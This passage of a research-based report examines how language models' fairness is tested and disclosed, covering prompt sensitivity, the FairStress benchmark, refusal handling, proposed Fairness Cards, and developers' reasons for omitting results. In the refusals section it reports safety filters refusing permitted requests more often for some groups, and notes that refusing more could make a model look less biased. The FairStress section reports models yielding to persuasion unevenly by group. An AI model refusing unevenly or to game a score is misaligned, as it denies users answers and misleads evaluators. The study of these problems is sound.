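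The rule looks at each group's own rate, so it doesn't measure unequal treatment. The last row of the table does, and by that measure the conflict prompts are the worst. Averaging over all four kinds of prompt shrinks the gap to 5.1 points. The largest average gap on any measure was 6.0 points, for how often the model used a title such as "Mr." (A caption in the paper puts every gap at or below 5%, but the appendix gives these two higher figures.)

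The occupation changed which group's responses the program flagged most often. Among nurses, it flagged 15.0% of responses about Christian men and 5.5% of those about Muslim men. Among CEOs, it flagged 3.0% of responses about Christian men and 12.0% of those about Muslim men.

The contrast between stories and memos is far too large to be chance, but some of it comes from the scoring. Words such as "quiet" and "emotional" are common in fiction, and the program would flag a story about a quiet office. The finding that no group crossed the threshold in memos could also easily have changed. Muslim men had 8 flagged memos out of 200, and three more would have put them over it. With the less random decoding setting alone, their rate was 7%.

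The evidence that random seeds matter is weak. In a smaller run with a fixed set of prompts, the rate for the worst group ranged from 9.4% to 12.5% across five seeds. There were only 32 responses per group for each seed, so that range is the difference between three flagged responses and four. Changing the decoding setting moved the groups' average rates by at most 2.3 points.

The researchers also tested a current model from Mistral in May 2026. They told it that one of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and the other an assistant, and asked it to guess which. Some prompts added irrelevant details about birdwatching and travel. With one version of those details and a low randomness setting, the model chose Elena in 50% of answers and Philippe in 26%. With a higher randomness setting, it chose Elena in 26% and Philippe in 28%. Vladimirova and colleagues describe this as a reversal.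 Elena's lead did disappear, but Philippe led by only one answer out of 50.

The study covers one small model in depth, with a crude scorer, but it shows that a result from one task, or an average over several, can badly misdescribe a model's behaviour on another task. The variation is also useful to customers, because a company that writes children's stories with the model needs the story column, and one that screens job applicants needs the memo column.

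### Whether test scores predict bias in use

A bias test could give the same result every time and still be a poor guide to how a model treats people in practice. Researchers first studied this with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. A common test, WEAT, can check, for example, whether the numbers for "he" are closer than those for "she" to the numbers for certain occupations. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) compared WEAT scores with the behaviour of systems built on the same embeddings. The systems, in English and Spanish, either detected hate speech or worked out whom a pronoun refers to. WEAT scores did not reliably predict bias in these systems.

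The difference matters because it is much easier to identify who is harmed by an application's errors than by a skewed set of numbers. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of a hate speech detector that wrongly removes posts in African-American English and makes their writers less visible.

Modern chatbots need different tests, but the problem remains. *Bias in Language Models*, the comparison by Lum and colleagues of artificial "trick tests" with realistic writing tasks, used three measures of gender bias. For each of 40 occupations, they took the share of texts about men minus the share about women. They then calculated:

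- **Skew**, the average of these differences, which shows whether a model favours men or women overall.
- **Neutrality**, the average size of the differences, ignoring their direction.
- **Stereotype**, the average difference between the share of texts that fit the occupation's stereotype and the share that don't.

The result can depend on the choice of measure. If a model makes 90% of its nurses women and 90% of its engineers men, the differences between the share of men and the share of women are -0.8 for nurses and +0.8 for engineers. The skew is zero, which looks perfect, but neutrality and stereotype are both 0.8, which is very poor.

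Lum and colleagues found that the medium-sized model of three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 was the least biased on all three trick tests. They then compared the three sizes on bedtime stories, descriptions of product users and English exercises, using three measures for each task. The medium-sized model was the least biased in two of these nine comparisons. Picking a size at random would identify the least biased model in three of the nine on average. Results were similar for four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM. The nine comparisons reuse the same texts, so they are weaker evidence than nine separate experiments.

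Results also differed between the realistic tasks. A model that does well on bedtime stories may do badly on product descriptions, so a developer can't solve the problem by replacing BBQ with a test based on bedtime stories. In 2025, *HALF* tested eight language models on a wider range of uses, covering nine areas of application, and reached a similar conclusion. None of the models was consistently fair, and larger or more capable models were not reliably fairer.

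Results also go out of date. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models from five providers whether to invest in start-ups, and how much, when the founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini repeated the audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in all. One model, requested under the same name a year later, had a significantly different pattern of bias. When providers retired a model, its successor had the same bias, but the size and form of the bias differed. Providers gave between zero and six months' notice of changes. A fairness score therefore needs a date and an exact model version. A developer can tell more easily than any customer when the model has changed.

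### Fair decisions that are easier to overturn

Most of these tests examine only a model's final answer. *FairStress*, which the American research institute Ai2 released in October 2026, also tests how firmly a model keeps to its decision. It contains 300 scenarios in 29 areas such as hiring, lending and medical care. The model chooses between two candidates in each scenario, for instance two patients who need the last dose of a drug. One candidate is clearly stronger in some scenarios, while in others both are strong in ways that are hard to compare.

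The test varies how the prompt conveys identity: not at all, through a name, through an indirect clue or through an explicit label. It also varies a persuasive statement in favour of one candidate, such as a claim that a senior leader has privately recommended them. Each statement is paired with one that makes the same case for the other candidate. Combining these variations gives more than 13 million test cases, and Ai2 also offers a selection of 50,000 for smaller test runs.

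The twin statements can reveal bias in how a model responds to pressure. In an invented example, a model picks the stronger candidate 95% of the time whether that person is Black or white, so an ordinary test finds no bias. But when someone argues for the weaker candidate, the model switches to that candidate in 20% of cases if the stronger candidate is Black and in 10% if the stronger candidate is white.

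Ai2 tested models including Claude, GPT, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and its own Olmo. The models treated equivalent candidates almost identically when given no demographic information, but less evenly as identity became more explicit. The same argument changed more or fewer decisions depending on which group it favoured, and the models' explanations also differed by group. A tester who signals identity only through names could therefore measure less bias than one who states it outright.

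Ai2's standard is that a model should apply the same criteria to everyone and be equally hard to persuade regardless of who benefits. Ai2 acknowledges that some people would want a model to take past discrimination into account and might see some of the unevenness as justified. The persuasive statements also make FairStress a stress test, so the relevance of its results depends on how often real users try to persuade a model this way. That may be common in a long conversation with a hiring manager and rare in automated screening.

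In *When AI Hesitates*, psychologist Calvin Lai (2026) reports a related pattern in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lai's team found that the models took more steps to process information that contradicted common stereotypes than information that confirmed them. The extra steps do no harm in themselves. But both studies found differences between groups that a test of final answers would miss, so a good score on such a test is weaker evidence of fairness than it appears.

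### How refusals change a score

Chatbots sometimes decline to answer, and Vladimirova and colleagues point out that many testers discard those cases. They cite Khorramrouz and Levy, who found that models' safety filters refuse at different rates depending on the gender, nationality, religion or sexual orientation in a request.

Suppose a tester sends 100 requests about each of two groups. For group A, the model refuses 2 requests and gives 10 stereotyped answers. For group B, it refuses 30 and gives 7 stereotyped answers. The result depends on how the tester counts:

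| Treatment of refusals | Group A | Group B | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 10 of 98 (10.2%) | 7 of 70 (10.0%) | No difference |
| Count them as harmless | 10 of 100 (10%) | 7 of 100 (7%) | B does better |
| Count them as harmful | 12 of 100 (12%) | 37 of 100 (37%) | B does far worse |

All three calculations are correct, but a developer who publishes only the first hides the fact that people asking about group B were fifteen times as likely to get no answer. Publishing each group's refusal rate next to the stereotype rate removes the ambiguity.

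Discarding other kinds of response causes the same problem. Lum and colleagues dropped any text without a gendered pronoun, although such a text is arguably the most neutral one a model can write. If a model wrote 30 stories about an engineer, and 9 used male pronouns, 1 used female pronouns and 20 used neither, the difference between the male and female shares would be 0.8 with the 20 dropped and about 0.27 with them included.

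Refusals had almost no effect on the Qwen experiment, where the model refused at most about one request in 800 for any group. Refusals matter more for products with strict safety filters. A developer could also make a model look less stereotyped by having it refuse more often, which would leave some users worse off.

### The Fairness Card

Vladimirova and colleagues propose that developers publish the details of a fairness test along with its result, in a document they call a Fairness Card. It would accompany a model card and have eight parts:

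| Part | What the developer states |
|---|---|
| Model and system | Version, date of the training data, and how the product differs from the underlying model |
| Intended use | Expected users, high-risk settings and uses to avoid |
| Harms | Which harms the tests cover, and whose view of harm they adopt |
| Groups | Protected attributes, how the tester identified them, and at least the main pairs of attributes in combination |
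| Test procedure | Prompts, paraphrases, decoding settings, seeds, number of samples and treatment of refusals |
| Measures | Scoring model or instructions to human raters, reasons for any pass mark, and refusal rates by group |
| Mitigations | Steps taken to reduce bias, and their side effects |
| Monitoring | Checks after release and how updates will appear in the card |

They also want developers to publish the result for the worst-off group and to show how much scores vary across paraphrases and seeds. Academic researchers could use a shorter version. Companies would have to cover the whole product, including system prompts and safety filters. A company that can't release its test data would still describe the procedure and say what it withheld and why.

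Current system cards contain some of this information, such as how OpenAI chose its prompts and whether Anthropic used a system prompt. OpenAI could add a confidence interval, and Anthropic could add a score for each group, from results they already have.

Critics could object that a standard form encourages box-ticking and makes a questionable number look authoritative. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that the card standardises what developers disclose and leaves the definition of fairness open, so readers can see and dispute the choices. They concede that a developer could still pick flattering prompts. Using the same prompts for every version of a model would make that harder. The card also goes out of date when a provider changes its model without notice, which is the problem Facchini documented.

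Before choosing a model, companies need to know how its behaviour varies between settings, and they rarely have the means to test every candidate themselves. This weakens another objection, that fairness tests should be left to the companies that use a model because what counts as fair depends on the setting.

### Capability tests are sensitive too

Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding also depend on prompts, settings and scoring methods, as Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge. Developers publish those scores anyway, usually with notes on how they ran the tests, so this sensitivity is not enough to explain why model cards rarely give fairness measurements.

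Small shifts matter more for a fairness result than for an accuracy score, because a fairness result compares groups. If a model is 90% accurate for one group and 87% for another, and a change of prompt can move either figure by one point, the accuracy figures are still roughly right, but the gap could be anything from one point to five. A developer has good reason not to use such a gap to rank models or to claim that one version is fairer than the last. But if the developer published both accuracy figures and the range, customers could still see that the gap is probably not as large as twenty points.

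Poor tests also don't explain which measurements are missing. The worst faults are in tests of stereotyping, where researchers disagree about what to measure. Tests of disparate performance can rely on known correct answers, such as the transcript of a recording. Yet in Reuel and colleagues' count, developers reported disparate performance about as rarely as bias. If bad tests were the main obstacle, they should report disparate performance much more often. A shortage of group labels may be keeping them from doing so, even though those figures would be the easiest to trust.

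## What developers say stops them

In interviews and surveys, developers say they lack demographic data and suitable measures, that nobody requires or rewards fairness testing, or that bias is an unwelcome subject. The lack of any requirement or reward is the best-supported explanation. Companies usually lack data on race and disability, but many have data on gender and age and could report on those. Hardly anyone in these studies describes a specific fairness result that their company measured and withheld. This may rarely happen, or people may not admit to it.

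### Ten interviews from 2025

Reuel and colleagues found that two-thirds of release reports had nothing on bias. They also interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two at universities and one for a civil society organisation. Seven were in the United States, and the others were in Canada, France and the UK. The researchers recruited them through their own professional contacts and then asked for referrals.

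A participant who works on model design at an American company said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that, in the current political climate, it was "something we downplay". The participant also said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulation.

Participants contrasted bias with sensitive content such as hate speech, which half of the release reports covered. A university researcher said that companies concentrate on toxicity because they already manage it as a risk to their reputation, and see less of that risk in bias and disparate performance. A participant from a start-up said that sensitive content is easier to define and measure. Both explanations fit the pattern in the reports, though the university researcher was describing companies from outside.

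Some obstacles were more practical. A participant at a company in France said that designing new evaluation methods takes a lot of time, and one at a non-profit said their organization lacked the research staff.

These remarks are informative but hard to interpret. A company that "downplays" bias might run fewer tests, run the same tests and publish less, or mention the subject less often. The interviewers also showed participants charts of the reporting trends before asking for reasons, so some answers may be guesses about the industry. Five company employees also can't represent all 54 developers in the count.

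### Larger studies and how they found people

Three older studies asked more people about fairness testing in detail. They predate ChatGPT, so they describe teams building products such as speech recognition, recruitment software and early chatbots. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) combined interviews with a survey. In *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) asked about access to demographic data. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) interviewed product managers, then guided their teams through planning a disaggregated evaluation in two 90-minute workshops.

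For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how American lenders test their models. The law has long prohibited discrimination in lending.

| Study | Who took part | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues | 35 interviewees from 25 teams at 10 companies; 267 survey respondents | Contacts, referrals, online groups, and teams whose products had made the news for bias |
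| Andrus and colleagues | 38 people from 26 organisations | Contacts, mailing lists, LinkedIn searches, press reports, referrals |
| Madaio and colleagues | 33 people from 10 teams at 3 companies; 7 teams finished | Emails, message boards about AI fairness, referrals |
| Reuel and colleagues | 10 people, 5 of them at companies | Contacts and referrals |
| Black and colleagues | 35 people from dozens of organisations | Contacts and referrals; over 100 people approached |

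None of these studies used a random sample. People who answer a message on a board about AI fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Companies with embarrassing results may also be missing. Many people Holstein and colleagues approached declined to take part, often because they feared bad press or revealing trade secrets. Some distrusted researchers, who they felt had built careers on criticising companies' products.

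### Most products never record race or disability

Almost every participant in Andrus and colleagues' study said that access to demographic data was a significant barrier. Nearly all companies that collected their own data had users' gender and age, and often used them to check for bias. Few had data on race outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance, so most did not test for racial bias. A participant at a social media company said that people ask "Where's race?" every time the company does one of these assessments.

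Disability data is scarce even in heavily regulated industries. One of Black and colleagues' participants said it was "much, much more difficult" to collect. In *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025), a more recent survey of people who work on machine learning, 49% still named a lack of complete and accurate demographic data as a challenge.

Many products don't use data on race, so developers would have to collect it just to measure fairness. Companies that sell software to other businesses often never see data about the people who use it. Privacy rules also limit what developers can do, and Andrus and colleagues found that legal teams often refused requests for new data even when the law might have allowed them.

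Asking users directly for demographic data can make them trust a company less. One social media team wanted the data to make search results more diverse, and surveyed users about providing it. Most objected, and some wondered what the company would then hide from them. Another participant said that asking about race was "off the table" because the public already distrusted how the company handled data. A participant in finance reported very low response rates to optional questions. Healthcare was an exception, since providers often need demographic information to treat patients.

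Some teams tried to make do with data about groups instead of individuals. Holstein and colleagues heard from educational software companies that usually can't collect pupils' race or gender. These companies sometimes know a whole school's demographics, but if only its gifted classes use the product, they can learn little about the users from the school's average.

Several teams in Madaio and colleagues' workshops considered testing on their own staff, who would volunteer their demographic details and samples of their writing. One participant pointed out that the test would cover only "people who type like us". It could easily miss the speakers of other dialects and languages for whom the product works worst.

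Instead of questioning all its users, however, a company can pay a much smaller group of volunteers to provide test cases and describe themselves. Some of Andrus and colleagues' participants had collected race data for user studies this way, with consent, payment and strict legal review. For many products, then, getting the missing data depends on cost and permission.

### How guessed labels distort a gap

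A company that can't ask people about their race or gender can guess it from other data. American lenders commonly use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from their surname and where they live. Other companies classify skin tone in photographs or guess an author's gender from their writing.

Holstein and colleagues describe a team that worked on automated hiring and had only applicants' names and IP addresses. The team built a tool, the "SETHtimator", to estimate each applicant's sex and ethnicity from this data. A data scientist on the team described it as "buggy", and the team decided not to use it. Other interviewees worried that a tool for detecting bias could be biased itself and would need its own audit.

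Random labeling mistakes make a group gap look smaller, because each labeled group contains some people from the other. Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of the 9,000 people in group A and 25% of the 1,000 people in group B. A labeling tool puts 10% of each group in the wrong one:

| | People | Model errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually in A | 9,000 | 450 | 5% |
| Actually in B | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
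| Labeled A | 8,200 | 430 | 5.2% |
| Labeled B | 1,800 | 270 | 15% |

The true gap is 20 percentage points, but the developer measures about 10. The tool correctly labels 90% of the people in each group, but A is so much larger than B that half of the people it labels B are really from A. If the groups were equal in size, the same tool would produce a measured gap of 16 points.

A developer who knows how accurate the labels are can correct for this. Let *a* be the share of people labeled A who really belong to A, and *b* the share of people labeled B who really belong to B. If the labeling mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors, then

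measured gap = true gap × (*a* + *b* - 1).

Here *a* is 8,100/8,200, or 98.8%, and *b* is 900/1,800, or 50%, so the measured gap is 48.8% of the true one. Even a small set of self-reported answers can help estimate *a* and *b*. A finance participant in Andrus and colleagues' study similarly used sparse survey responses to check race data from other sources.

The correction fails if the two kinds of mistake are connected. Suppose a hiring model penalises distinctively Black names, and the developer guesses race from names. The developer will tend to count Black applicants with less distinctive names, whom the model treats relatively well, as white. The applicants left in the Black group are the ones the model treats worst, so the measured gap may be larger than the true one.

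Some participants also objected on principle to guessing, because they thought it undignified to assign people a race or sexual orientation without their consent. Yet a guess is sometimes more relevant than a self-reported label. If users of a website treat one another differently by race, they are responding to the race they perceive, which may not match what a person would put on a form.

### Little money, time or reward for testing

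In Holstein and colleagues' survey, only 21% of respondents said that their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", while 36% said "not at all". Only about a quarter of respondents were asked whether their team had fairness metrics or targets, and 23% of those (about 16 people out of 70) said this described their team very accurately. With so few people, that figure is a rough guide at best. Interviewees said that their employers didn't generally reward fairness work, and many did it on their own initiative.

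Some developers had trouble finding a suitable measure. Published fairness metrics mostly concerned decisions about who gets a loan or a job, and were little use to teams working on web search or image captions. In the later workshops, speech recognition teams had a standard measure, word error rate, but most other teams had to debate what good performance meant. A text-prediction team normally counted how often users accepted a suggestion, which doesn't show whether the suggestion was good. Participants in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) still described conflicting definitions of fairness and no consistent way to evaluate it.

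Business priorities also influenced the choice of measure. Madaio and colleagues worked with a team building a fraud detector for money-transfer companies. Its fraud specialists wanted a strict model, and the commercial side wanted one that flagged fewer customers. The argument "came close to becoming a literal fight". The team eventually deferred to its commercial clients, and nobody consulted the people whose transfers the system might wrongly block.

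Teams also had to decide which groups to test first. Some favoured groups they already had data on or whose problems were easy to fix. One participant gave British English speakers as an example of an easy fix, though these speakers are unlikely to be among the worst served. Others considered which failures would go viral or make headlines. Most teams released products first in the most valuable markets, and one manager said there was no budget for the data and labeling that more tests would need.

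After the first workshop session, the researchers encouraged each team to continue planning its evaluation. When they returned two to six weeks later, none of the seven teams had discussed it. The teams probably put other work first, since ignorance and indifference seem unlikely explanations for volunteers who had just spent 90 minutes on the subject with expert help.

Similarly, 87% of respondents to the 2025 diversity survey agreed that diverse datasets make AI fairer, but only 41% said that their organisation audited its datasets for inclusiveness. Such an audit checks who is represented in the data, so even these organisations may not have measured how well their models work for each group.

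### Lenders test because regulators check

American lenders face some of the same obstacles, but they test anyway. Black and colleagues interviewed people at institutions covered by fair-lending law, and all of them described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. One participant in a legal role said the firm "wouldn't even do this review" without the legal risk. That person worried more about regular examinations by regulators than about lawsuits.

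The lenders' treatment of race is the best evidence that missing demographic data doesn't always prevent fairness measurement. Outside mortgages, lenders generally don't have borrowers' self-reported race. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, had published a paper on estimating race with BISG, a method that uses surnames and addresses, and many firms took this as permission to do the same. The method won't work everywhere, because some developers, such as the maker of an anonymous chatbot, may not have the names and addresses that lenders do.

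Firms tended to test only as much as regulators expected. An engineer said firms mostly tested for gaps by race and sex, although the law protects other groups. Firms were "not very interested" in finding ways to test for the rest, because regulators were satisfied. Some lenders didn't test certain models at all. A participant at one bank saw little value in statistical tests of models that used ordinary credit data, partly because it wasn't clear what the bank would change in response.

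Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller lenders, and they warn that participants may have described their firms too favourably. But the participants' claim that only fear of regulators made them test for discrimination is more believable, because people who wanted to flatter their employers would be unlikely to say it. The CFPB has narrowed its lending rule since the interviews, so firms may now test less.

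### What a prompt changes

Authors also leave fairness out of model cards when nothing in their work reminds them to include it. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, checked 132 model cards and similar documents against a list of 22 yes-or-no questions. About 35% discussed ethics or bias in some way, but fewer than 10% supported this with a concrete measurement. In one card, all the company said about bias was that it had tried to avoid it by leaving demographic data out of the model.

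The researchers looked mainly at the cards, so they would have missed some measurements in linked papers, as would a customer who read only the card. They found 45 documents that linked to an academic paper without summarising its main points.

Software that makes reporting easier did not solve the problem. In 2020, Google released a Model Card Toolkit that can copy test statistics from a developer's code into a model card. Bhat and colleagues found only one GitHub project that had used it to produce a model card.

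They built a different tool, DocML, which works inside JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write code and notes. It displays the sections of a model card next to the code, explains what belongs in each one and links to good examples. DocML warns authors who try to export a card with empty sections. It also links parts of the card to the relevant code, so authors can keep the two consistent.

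Sixteen people took part in the DocML study, eight using the tool and eight working without it. The researchers recruited them through social media and personal contacts and assigned them to the two groups at random. Everyone learned about the model card proposal beforehand. Each person then had about 20 minutes to choose a model and improve an incomplete card, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card.

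In this small test, three of the eight people with DocML added information about ethics. One described the possible effects on two particular groups, and the other two noted that the model used race and ethnicity. The people without DocML knew about model cards, but none of them wrote about ethics. They mostly added performance results.

The result is only suggestive. If DocML had no effect and three of the 16 people would have written about ethics anyway, there was a 10% chance that all three would be assigned to the DocML group. Because of a technical fault, one of the three didn't have access to the tool until the end of the second task. DocML also didn't help people spot mistakes. The researchers had planted three inconsistencies in the original card, and the DocML group fixed nine in total, compared with ten in the other group.

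None of the additions Bhat and colleagues describe was an error rate for a group. A prompt may remind authors to write about fairness, but to publish a number they also need a test set with group labels and time to run the test. Most participants were also fairly inexperienced, and only five had used this kind of software professionally. A large company's system card involves many more people.

### How far people's own accounts can separate the reasons

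The obstacles fall into three types, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Obstacle | What people describe | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| They can't measure | No race or disability data, no suitable metric | Paid test groups, better metrics, labels of known accuracy |
| Nobody asks them to measure | No budget, target, customer demand or regulator | A requirement from customers, managers or the law |
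| They measure but don't publish | Results stay with legal or compliance staff; the company downplays bias | A duty to disclose, or protection for those who do |

In practice the types overlap. A participant in Andrus and colleagues' study said that lawyers weighed the benefits of testing for bias against the risk that results would leak or come out in a lawsuit. Others said it was often easier not to collect the data. An engineer at such a company could truthfully say that the team has no race data, even though the company chose not to collect it for fear of what it would show.

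The engineer who built a model might not know why its card lacks fairness measurements. At many lenders, only compliance staff can see race data and the results of discrimination tests. Black and colleagues heard that these staff sometimes told developers to change a model without showing them what was wrong. One firm gave its developers a tool that estimated bias but limited how often they could use it, so that they couldn't work out anyone's race by trial and error. Developers in this position can't put the results in a model card and, if interviewed, might not know that any exist.

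Some teams have unpublished findings of some kind. In a survey by Holstein and colleagues, 49% of about 170 respondents said their team had found possible fairness problems in its products. Of the rest, 80% suspected there were problems they hadn't detected. But a team can learn of a problem from a single customer complaint, so these figures don't show how many teams had measured a gap between groups that they could have published.

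Reuel and colleagues came closest to asking developers directly why they leave fairness measurements out. Their interview guide included a question about which internal evaluations the participant's organisation had left unreported, and why, but their results quote no answer to it. Participants could decline any question they weren't allowed to answer, and those bound by confidentiality agreements would have had to, so the lack of a quoted answer is weak evidence either way.

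People also have reasons to prefer some explanations over others. They can say they lack the data without blaming anyone, and a fairness specialist who wants a larger budget may emphasise the lack of support from managers. Statements that make the speaker's employer look worse, such as the admission that a company downplays bias, deserve more weight. A researcher would need to compare companies' internal test records with their published cards to find out how often they withhold results.

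## Incentives and legal risks of publishing a number

In economic theory, companies gain from withholding fairness results mainly when buyers can't tell whether a silent company has run a test, though interviews can't show how often companies do this. Legal risk adds to the incentive to withhold results, especially for models that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Laws on demographic data also make some comparisons difficult, particularly by race, religion and disability. These laws don't explain missing scores on stereotype tests such as BBQ, because the questions in those tests are about invented people.

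### When buyers know that every company has tested

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that staying silent doesn't protect a seller when buyers know it has information to disclose. Economists call this result unravelling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides by Smith, illustrates it with students deciding whether to reveal their grades. The same reasoning applies to fairness measurements.

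Suppose a test scores each company's model from 0 (least fair) to 1 (fairest), the scores are spread evenly, and buyers know that every company has run the test. If only companies above 0.9 publish, the silent ones have scores between 0 and 0.9, which average 0.45. Buyers assume that each silent company scores 0.45, so a company scoring 0.8 does better by publishing. Once every company above 0.45 has published, the silent ones average 0.225, so those above 0.225 publish too. This continues until only a company scoring 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

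The argument assumes that publishing is free. Smith also presents a version, developed by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in the early 1980s, in which publishing has a fixed cost *c*. The company at the threshold *T* gains nothing either way, so its score minus the cost equals the average score of the silent companies. With evenly spread scores that average is *T*/2, which gives

*T* - *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*.

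If bad press and legal review hurt a company as much as losing 0.1 points would, companies that score below 0.2 don't publish their scores. If the harm is equivalent to losing 0.5 points, no company publishes.

### When buyers can't tell who has tested

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even facts that rivals couldn't use. In Dye's model, some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none, so buyers can't tell whether a silent manager is ignorant or hiding bad news.

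Let *p* be the share of companies that haven't tested. Their true scores average 0.5. The silent group also includes tested companies with scores below *T*, which average *T*/2. A company exactly at the threshold has the same score as the average silent company:

*T* = [*p* × 0.5 + (1 - *p*) × *T* × *T*/2] / [*p* + (1 - *p*) × *T*].

The solution is *T* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*). For 100 companies, it gives these results:

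| Companies that have tested | Threshold for publishing | Publish | Tested but silent | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 29 | 21 | 50 |
| 90 | 0.24 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

When half of the companies have tested, a company that scores 0.2 can stay silent, and buyers will assume it scored 0.41. Published scores average 0.71, while the average across all companies is 0.5, so anyone who reads only published results will think models are fairer than they are. When 90 companies have tested, about as many hide their results as before, but more than twice as many publish them.

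A company loses very little by not publishing a score when few companies have tested. If only ten have, buyers assume a silent company would score 0.49, almost the same as the average.

Dye's basic model gives companies no reason to avoid testing. If a test is free and a company can hide the result, testing can only help, because the company can publish a good score and hide a bad one. The reasons to avoid testing come from outside the model. Tests take money and staff time, and a hidden result may come out through a leak or a lawsuit. A company that is known to have tested also can't explain its silence by saying it has no score. If half of the other companies have tested, a company that suspects its score is 0.2 can count on being treated as if it scored 0.41, as long as it runs no test.

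If a rule made companies state whether they had tested for fairness, even without giving the result, buyers could treat a missing result from a company that had tested as a sign that the result was bad. The rule would therefore put pressure on companies with bad results.

### How the AI market differs from the model

Both models depend on buyers being willing to pay more for a fairer product, but the people a biased product harms are often not its buyers. A job applicant doesn't choose the software that screens applications, and the employer who does may care more about price and speed.

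The models also assume that a company either publishes a true result or publishes nothing. Developers run most fairness tests themselves and choose the prompts and measures, so a company with a poor result can look for a test that gives a better one. Buyers then have to interpret scores they can't compare, such as Anthropic's results on BBQ and OpenAI's on a test with users' names. A company gains little by publishing a good score if the score doesn't clearly distinguish a good model from a bad one.

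In Dye's model, companies that hadn't tested would benefit from proving it, since buyers would then treat them as average. Yet Reuel and colleagues found no developer that said it had not tested for something. Such an admission is hard to prove, and it might make a company look careless.

Smith points out that real managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict. They may want a reputation for candour, or fear that investors will sue if they delay. Reputation may matter in AI too, as Anthropic published Claude Sonnet 5's fall in accuracy on BBQ when it could have left the figure out. But fear of lawsuits may discourage AI companies from disclosing, because a published fairness gap can help someone who sues for discrimination.

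### Whether a fuller card attracts users

The most direct evidence on whether documentation benefits developers comes from a trial that Liang and colleagues ran on Hugging Face in November 2022. They chose 42 fairly popular models whose cards were missing or no longer than 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote new cards for them, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The researchers then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, both for these models and for 92 similar ones whose cards they left unchanged.

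| | New cards | Change in weekly downloads | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch, week of 7 November | 26 | +2.2% | -1.5% to +5.9% |
| Second batch, week of 14 November | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |

Downloads rose by 2.4% in the first batch's comparison group, so the new cards in that batch made no visible difference. The second batch's 29% rise looks like a real effect, because downloads in its comparison group did not change significantly.

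Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving, on 24 November, fell within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models should have corrected for a general holiday slowdown. With only 16 models in the second batch, a few that happened to become popular could have produced much of the rise. The abstract of the later journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), does not mention the trial.

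Even a reliable 29% rise would be weak evidence about the effect of fairness numbers, because the trial tested whole cards, which also explain what a model does and how to use it. The models were also free. The trial therefore doesn't show that publishing an error rate for each group attracts customers, and a bad rate could drive them away. A useful trial would compare similar models whose cards differ only in whether they include fairness results, and would cover both good and bad results.

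### What a group error rate reveals to rivals

Publishing a model's error rates reveals few of the details that companies have good reason to keep secret. A rival that learns the model is wrong for 5% of one group and 25% of another still doesn't have its weights, its training data or the method used to build it.

A speech recognition company that publishes a high error rate for one dialect tells competitors which customers they might win. Companies in other industries hide similar weaknesses. Smith cites a 2007 study by Berger and Hann in which managers withheld the results of separate business segments that their internal accounts recorded. Berger and Hann attributed this partly to the harm of informing competitors. A company-wide average can hide a struggling division, just as an overall error rate can hide a poorly served group.

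This argument is weaker for a model that anyone can use. A rival can record speakers of several dialects and test the product on the recordings, and American law protects a trade secret only if outsiders can't readily work it out by proper means. Developers also publish scores on coding and mathematics tests, which show rivals where a model is weak in areas that may matter more to sales.

Secrecy is a better reason to withhold the materials behind a number than the number itself. A developer may want to keep test questions private so that nobody trains a model on them, and it has to protect the personal data of the people who took part. Publishing the results isn't risky for most models, but it could be for some security products. If a fraud detector misses more fraud among one kind of customer, criminals could use the published rate to decide whom to impersonate.

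### European limits on sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts some of the measurements that Mitchell and colleagues asked for. Its Article 9 generally bans organisations from using "special categories" of personal data. Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, compares these categories with the six characteristics covered by EU discrimination directives:

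| Protected by EU discrimination directives | Special category under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes |
| Disability | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes |
| Age | No |
| Gender | No |

The ban in Article 9 of the GDPR doesn't cover data on age or gender, so it can't explain why a card has no comparison between women and men or between older and younger people. Other GDPR rules still apply to this data, but they don't include such a ban.

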